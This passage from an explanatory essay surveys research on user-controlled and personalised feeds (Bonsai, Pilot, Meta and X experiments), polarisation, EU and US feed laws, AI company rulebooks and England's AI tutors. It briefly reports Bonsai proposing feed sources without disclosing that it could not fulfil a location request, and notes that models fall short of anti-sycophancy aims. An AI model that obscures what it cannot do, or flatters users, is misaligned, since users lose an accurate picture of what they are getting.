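| Use of content on new interests | No significant change | +0.16% |

People chose the new buttons about three times as often as the fixed options beside them. But the buttons improved the feed only when the ranking used people's answers, and even then dismissals of posts fell by only about 2%. That average includes many people who never used the controls, so the benefit to those who did may be larger. Xu and colleagues say a key limitation is that only a small share of users give any feedback.

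The experiment tested one-tap buttons, not typed requests. The researchers checked the scoring model against 1,029 examples labelled by people. It was right 95.8% of the time, but this overstates how well it finds matching posts, because most posts don't match what a user has asked for. The model found about three quarters of the posts that did match, and about a quarter of the posts it picked did not match.

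### From a written wish to a ranking

Two research systems on Bluesky let users change the goal as well as the topics. The first, described by El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, turns a written description into a feed in four steps:

1. **Planning:** A language model reads the description and suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, along with instructions about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of these.
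2. **Sourcing:** The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days, and looks for new ones every half hour.
3. **Curating:** A language model gives each post a relevance score from 0 to 10. Posts that the user "strongly prefers" get 8 to 10, posts she hasn't mentioned get 3 or 4, and posts she never wants to see get 0, which removes them.
4. **Ranking:** The software ranks the remaining posts by relevance, by how recent they are and by popularity, then combines the three rankings with a Borda count, the points system that the food charity's algorithm used, weighted by what the user cares about most.

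Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the number of reposts and twice the number of replies. Suppose the student asks for research and news on hospital staffing, without insults, and three posts remain after the third step. In this invented example, a "focused" feed gives relevance a weight of 0.6, recency 0.3 and popularity 0.1. A "trending" feed gives them weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

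| Post | Relevance points | Recency points | Popularity points | Focused total | Trending total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New study of staffing levels | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Local hospital changes its shifts | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Popular joke about night shifts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The user can choose the focused feed, which puts the study first, or the trending feed, which puts the joke first. On Instagram, she doesn't make that choice herself.

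Most of Bonsai's judgements were good, but it made many mistakes. Seven people checked posts from 14 of its feeds against the users' instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said Bonsai should have excluded another 7%.

The second system is Pilot, which Goyal and colleagues built so that the ranking follows fixed rules. It collects up to 2,000 posts from at most five sources, and a language model labels each post with a few topics. If a user writes "less politics", a language model proposes up to eight rules, and nothing changes until she accepts them. The software removes posts that match an exclusion filter. If there are inclusion filters, it keeps only posts that match at least one of them. It can then rank what is left by:

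priority = −g × ln(2 + age in hours) + the weights of all matching rules

Here g determines how fast posts sink as they age. The user can choose 2.8 ("Fresh first"), 1.8 ("Balanced") or 0.5 ("Timeless").

Suppose the student gives posts about research a weight of +2. On the balanced setting, a brand-new post about something else scores −1.2, and a research post from ten hours ago scores −4.5 + 2 = −2.5, so the research post ranks lower. On the timeless setting, the scores are −0.3 and 0.8, so the research post ranks higher. Whether +2 is enough therefore depends on another setting.

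Bonsai's language model can assess qualities that are hard to turn into rules, such as whether a post is insulting. Pilot is easier to check because the same posts and rules always produce the same order, and the software can show which rule moved a post.

### What people can't put into words

Goyal and colleagues first gave seven people an early version of Pilot and asked them to build feeds on subjects they cared about. They used filters as firm rules and weights to express preferences. One participant liked filters because their effect was "binary", while another avoided them for fear of missing something and relied almost entirely on weights. Participants mostly added exclusion filters when they saw something they disliked.

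The early version could match only authors and exact words. One participant who wanted less politics couldn't find keywords that covered it, so they lowered the priority of particular authors instead. Another had to list every spelling of "sci-fi".

The researchers then added more controls and had ten people try three versions in a session of about 75 minutes. The simplest had buttons to set how often similar posts appeared. The middle version added keyword and author filters, written requests and an editable list of the user's rules. The most complete version also had weights, topic matching, explanations of why each post appeared, and a way to undo changes.

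The software had to infer why people pressed a reaction button, and it got the reason wrong at least once for seven of the ten people. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and Pilot recorded that they disliked art and design. Another objected to a news outlet but had no way to say that the topic was fine. The fullest version reduced this problem by giving each of a post's topics its own button, so someone who saw a post about Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for less of one and more of the other.

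None of the versions let people describe the feed as a whole. Six of the ten people wanted more variety, more balance or a few unfamiliar posts, but the controls worked on only one kind of content at a time. One person wanted about a tenth of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences.

Bonsai's users could express a wider range of preferences because they could write whatever they liked. One got a feed that kept colleagues' posts about research but dropped their posts about politics. Others still had difficulty stating their preferences. One found it hard to describe their own sense of humour. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that upset them, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people couldn't escape the conflict.

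Users also asked Bonsai for things it couldn't do. One asked for posts from people nearby, but Bonsai had no location data. It still suggested sources, without making clear that it couldn't meet the request.

### Asking better questions

People may leave out what matters because nobody asks them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* tested a language-model interviewer that asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what makes a post good or bad. After each answer, the user says how important that preference is. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked which region that meant. The participant answered north-east Ohio, and the new feed had fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

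In the experiment, 400 people first wrote a description of a feed they wanted. Half then did the interview, while the others wrote a second description using a list of points to consider. Each person compared the top twenty posts from their first and second feeds. People preferred the interview feed to their first feed more often than the reverse, while the list of points made little difference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feed from their first description.

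That is a modest gain, and the interview sometimes backfired. Some people found the new feed repetitive. One *Star Wars* fan got fewer posts about *Star Wars* after the interview, because too few of them also met all the fan's other preferences. The researchers chose from a fixed collection of 20,000 posts, so a larger one might have helped.

The people interviewed also rated the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. The researchers suggest that the interview made them pickier. The study ended after one sitting, so we don't know whether they would still have been using the new feed a month later.

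### Effort and preference debt

Four of Pilot's ten users found a version with fewer controls more demanding than a fuller one. They got tired of not knowing whether a change would work and of having to fix it when it didn't. Six users trusted the middle version to interpret their requests correctly, compared with eight for the simplest version and nine for the fullest. The middle version listed users' rules without showing how those rules had changed their feeds.

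The more controls a version had, the more people said the controls got in the way of reading. One of the ten said so about the simplest version, three about the middle one and five about the fullest. Most people also didn't use every control. With the fullest version, nine pressed the reaction buttons but only four wrote a request.

Quick reactions also add to what Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt". A reaction may create a rule that is too broad, never matches anything or conflicts with another rule, and the user has to fix it later. One participant emptied their feed by excluding a dietary keyword. Another expected to spoil the feed with quick reactions and to repair it every couple of days. A third started by cleaning up the existing rules because they thought new ones would only confuse matters.

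The researchers suggest that software should flag contradictory rules, merge repeated ones and let temporary ones expire. Threads lets requests expire after three days, but people then have to repeat any that they want to last longer.

Seven of Pilot's ten users said they would open their list of rules only every week or two, but they were guessing after one session. Participants always tried the simplest version first, two had taken part in the earlier study, and most worked or studied in science or technology. A study of ten people is useful for finding problems but can't show how common they are.

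Bonsai's study is better evidence of what people do after the first hour, because its 15 Bluesky users kept the tool for a median of 11 days. Four put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made small changes and then left the feed alone. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either gave up or built a different one that suited them better. All 15 had volunteered to test a feed builder and 14 were academics, so disappointment could well be more common among ordinary users.

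Some of the effort replaced work participants were already doing. One participant said that on other feeds they had to be careful about liking or replying to a post, in case the algorithm sent them more of the same. With Bonsai, they could like a friend's post simply to be kind.

The longest of these studies of written requests lasted a month, so they don't show whether people maintain their feeds for a year, or whether doing so leaves them better off. Meta ran its experiment for longer, but measured clicks and dismissals instead of asking people whether they preferred the result.

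### When users act together

The controls described so far change the user's own feed. Users can also try to change what the system recommends to others, as TikTok users do when they replay a video to help it spread. *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) uses game theory to examine when this makes users better off as a group.

In this model, the platform can't track every user's exact tastes, so it approximates them with a few broad patterns, which may leave out the tastes of a small group. In an extreme example, a platform keeps only one pattern and has to choose between two kinds of video for four viewers. The ratings are invented.

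| Viewer | Cookery videos | Videos in sign language |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 |
| Sum of squared ratings | 75 | 73 |

With one pattern and two options, everyone gets the option with the higher sum of squared ratings. Here that is cookery, with 75 against 73 for signed videos. The first three viewers value cookery at 5 each and the fourth at 0, for a total of 15. If the first viewer pretends to like signed videos as much as cookery and rates them 5, their sum rises to 82 and everyone gets signed videos instead. The first three viewers actually value these at 4 each and the fourth at 5, so the total value rises to 17.

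Fedorova and colleagues identify conditions under which this kind of exaggeration raises users' total benefit. They also show that the platform can gain, which gives it less reason to prevent the practice. They tested such strategies on book ratings from Goodreads.

The first three viewers each give up a little for the fourth, so the tactic depends on goodwill. It also depends on knowing what others want, and real users can't see a table like this one. A group that wanted to spread bad medical advice could exaggerate its ratings in the same way, which would probably reduce the total benefit.

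## Does tailoring weaken common ground, and who sets its limits?

All four viewers in the sign-language video example ended up watching the same thing. Critics of personalised feeds worry instead that people will have less and less in common. Their worry combines three claims: people see different things, they come to believe different things, and they grow more hostile to one another. Any of these can be true without the others. The nursing student and her neighbour could read different news and still agree about hospital funding, or disagree about it and remain friends.

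### What Facebook users saw in 2020

Academics and Meta researchers worked together to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from their own side. Most users therefore saw content mainly from like-minded sources or sources with no clear leaning, but few saw content only from their own side.

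Political news was more divided. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes another part of the project, which covered 208 million users. The average news site that conservatives saw had an audience 35 percentage points more conservative than the average site that liberals saw. The gap was wider in what the feed showed people than in what they could have seen, and wider still in what they clicked on or shared. Pages and groups were more divided than friends were, so users' own choices explain part of the gap. However, links to political news made up only 3.9% of what people saw.

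It is fairly safe to conclude that people with different politics see different things, and that both the ranking and their own choices contribute.

### Three months with a different feed

The project also tested whether changing the feed would change people's attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained almost half as much uncivil content but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. After three months, the two groups had similar views on political issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge.

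In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues moved content from like-minded sources lower in some users' feeds, which cut its share from about 54% to 36%. Most of the content that replaced it came from sources with no clear leaning, rather than from political opponents. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. In another experiment, described by Iyer, removing reshared posts from people's feeds didn't affect polarisation either.

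These results are strong evidence against large, quick effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. Three months during a bitter election may also be too short to undo the effects of years on the platform.

The comparison between the chronological feed and the usual ranked one has a further problem. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm as an emergency measure to reduce false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced the amount of misinformation users saw, so Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. This casts more doubt on their findings about untrustworthy content than on those about polarisation.

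Some readers may distrust the studies because Meta took part. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, Meta could not censor results, and the lead academics had the final say on the research. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to observe its work, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

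### Switching the algorithm on

The 2020 experiments took the algorithm away from people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also gave it to people who had not been using it. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

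The table shows how switching feeds changed people's answers and whom they followed, compared with people who did not switch. All figures are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
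| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21.

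The algorithm cut news organisations' share of posts from 27% in the chronological feed to 11%, and raised political activists' share from 22% to 27%. Some users then began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why the Meta experiments found no effect. The explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else, and there were only about 1,200 of them.

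This is good evidence that a feed can change what people believe, but it is less clear that it drives their beliefs apart. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw slightly more from the other side, but their opinions hardly moved. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, which would have widened the gap between the parties on these issues, but the sample was too small to be sure of that.

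If everyone had moved in the same direction, people would have had more in common, but only because one company's ranking had influenced them all. Sunstein's complaint about the Daily Me wouldn't cover this, although many people would find it at least as worrying.

### Do feeds make people more hostile?

Researchers usually measure hostility between parties by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A large gap between someone's ratings of their own side and the other is called affective polarisation. Switching X's algorithm on or off made no difference to this gap, but changing how much hostile material people see does seem to have a small effect.

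In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,256 Americans who used X in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any with at least four. A browser extension changed people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved flagged posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them, and in the other it added flagged posts so that people saw 23% more.

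People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges that come close to zero, but they are more convincing because they point in opposite directions. Three quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, though not in the survey afterwards.

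In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users on their computers. The 9,386 participants either kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives, most of which other researchers had proposed in a competition. The first promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. The second did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and the fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

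On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees and lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 SD. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Two alternatives had significant effects individually, each about 0.04 SD: promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones, and adding news. The researchers found no effect on empathy for opponents or on support for partisan violence.

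Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three, so the polarisation result, which only just passes the usual threshold, could be due to chance. I'm less suspicious of it because Piccardi's experiment found something similar.

 All five alternatives also pointed the same way, although they shared a control group.

Both teams express their results as years of growth in dislike of the other party. In the United States, that dislike has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a change of 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because 1.5 degrees is very little on a 100-degree scale and nobody knows whether the change would last if the feed went back to normal.

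The difference from the 2020 results may be due to how much politics people saw, since reordering a feed with little politics in it is unlikely to change how people feel about a party. In Piccardi's experiment, which excluded people with hardly any politics in their feeds, 32% of posts were about politics or social issues and about a tenth were hostile enough to flag. On Facebook in 2020, political content was 6.9% of what the median user saw.

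With the alternatives, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), especially when the software added news or challenged stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A platform could therefore reduce hostility a little without losing much business, though its users might like it slightly less.

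### What these experiments can't measure

All these experiments changed some people's feeds while everyone else kept the old ones. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians and other prolific posters might adapt to it. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit. That is reasonable, since people who post for attention tend to post what the ranking rewards, but these experiments didn't test it.

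The same limitation applies to Sunstein's worry about lost common experience. Two people can't discuss a story unless both have seen it, so giving one of them a better feed doesn't help much. The closest test is the alternative that added news, up to 15% of the feed, which had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news.

Experiments in more artificial settings can put whole groups under one algorithm. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes one with American participants, in which the choice of algorithm affected how accurate and how polarised their beliefs became. It suggests that regulation may be necessary, because platforms may not adopt the alternative algorithms if these threaten their profits.

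Of the three claims, the evidence clearly supports the one about what people see. There is some evidence for the one about beliefs, but most of it comes from one platform in one summer. Hostile posts probably make people slightly more hostile, but there is little sign that personalised ranking itself does. Comparable trials of chatbots are hard to find, even though some chatbots mirror their users' politics.

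### When everyone uses the same model

A company could avoid fragmentation by giving everyone the same chatbot with no memory, but people's ideas might then become too similar. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, "Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content", 293 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories written with AI ideas were better, particularly when the writer was not very creative. But those stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones did, so writers who each had a good reason to use the ideas made the collection as a whole less varied.

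The model's defaults also influence what people converge on. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. This is the same problem the couple in Jaipur had, except that here the users' own writing changed.

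Personalisation might help keep Indian and American writing distinct by suggesting Diwali to one writer and Christmas to another. But a profile can also sharply reduce the range of suggestions a chatbot gives any one person. An Indian writer who is offered only Diwali has less choice than before, even if Indians and Americans now write about different things.

The two worries are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of output. It is good for every nursing student to be told the same drug dose and bad for them all to write the same essay. A chatbot could easily do the reverse, giving everyone the same prose style while adjusting its account of the facts to suit each user.

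### What the law lets users change

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

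A user can therefore refuse a profiled feed, but the Act doesn't let her change the formula behind it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments gave her this choice, and companies design the alternative.

Design details can make such a right nearly useless. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice of feed, after Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled one.

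The Act was unlikely to restore common ground, because two people with chronological feeds still see different posts if they follow different accounts. The experiments also suggest that switching off X's algorithm does not reverse the political effect it has already had, and that a chronological feed can contain more untrustworthy material. The option to switch off is easier to defend on grounds of privacy and control.

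Children get more protection. The Act bans adverts that use profiling to target them. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also recommend that feeds give more weight to what children say they want than to what they do, and that children be able to reset their feeds. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the law.

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 against what they call addictive feeds. In general, platforms may not show people under 18 a feed based on data about them or their devices unless a parent agrees. Minors can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. The legislature sets the default, and the child needs a parent's consent to change it. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules. Technology companies challenged California's law as a restriction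 on free speech, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand.

These laws treat engagement ranking as something a teenager can't safely agree to. They give her stated wishes less weight than the European guidelines do, although both would let her follow a hospital's account and read its posts.

### What the companies let users change

For chatbots, most of the limits come from the companies that make them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds an application, then the user's. Defaults, such as the usual tone, rank lowest, and a user can change them by asking. Neither developers nor users can remove the top-level rules, which forbid, for example, sexual content involving children and help with weapons of mass destruction.

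The Spec also sets limits on tailoring. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, but the way she phrases an objective question shouldn't change the factual part of the answer. Models also shouldn't produce political content that manipulates particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics. These rules come close to a shared standard for facts, but they describe OpenAI's aims, and tests of sycophancy show that models can fall well short of such aims.

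Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, last revised in January 2026. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict or extend what it does, and users can adjust it further within those limits, for example by asking for swearing or brutal feedback. A few absolute prohibitions apply to everybody, such as those on helping with biological weapons or an illegitimate seizure of extreme power. To protect users, Claude must also tell them what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is in danger, whatever the business has instructed.

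Both documents resemble Kirk and colleagues' three tiers, except that companies rather than states wrote most of the top tier. OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people in 2025 and changed parts of the Spec in response, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The thousand Americans who wrote rules for Anthropic's experimental model had no vote on the constitution Anthropic now uses.

A user who dislikes these limits can move to another company's chatbot. A pupil whose school has picked her tutor usually can't.

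### England's AI tutors

England's Department for Education is trying out AI tutoring tools in schools, mainly for pupils whose families can't afford private tutors. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that the department expects the scheme to benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 and 10 (aged about 13 to 15) within two years. Six British companies became its development partners in June, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

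The department decides what the tools must do, and the companies decide how to build them. A tool may give each pupil different problems, but it can't change the national exams they will take. How much a pupil or her teacher will be able to adjust a tool depends largely on what the department requires.

Tutors want the government to consult them before it introduces the tools widely. Kenney reports that they fear the tools will lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk. Tutors have a stake in this because the tools could replace some of their work, but their concern about oversight deserves to be taken seriously. The AI in Eedi's trial did well under human supervision, which is little evidence of how a tool would do when it talks to pupils alone.

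A more basic objection is that the government has planned how to introduce AI tutors while leaving the public little room to ask whether schools should use them at all. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises Ben Williamson's study of three years of English policy. Williamson describes a plan to build prototypes, test them in pilots and then extend a standard model of AI tutoring across the country. Such a plan can reveal that a tool works badly, but Williamson thinks the decision to use AI tutors in the first place deserves wider democratic debate.

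The department has also awarded a consultancy a £300,000 contract to write national standards on how teachers should use AI, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026). These standards are separate from the requirements for the tutoring tools, but they raise the same question of who writes a standard that applies to everyone.

There is a good case for national requirements. A single school can't easily test whether a tutor gives wrong answers or handles a distressed child badly, and it has little power to make a company fix the problem. But a mistake in a national standard affects every school. On 1 December, Tes reported researchers' warning that the evidence base for AI tutors is "lacking", while the government still plans to introduce them for disadvantaged pupils. Those pupils have the most to gain from effective AI tutors but are the least able to pay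 for a human tutor if the tools don't work.
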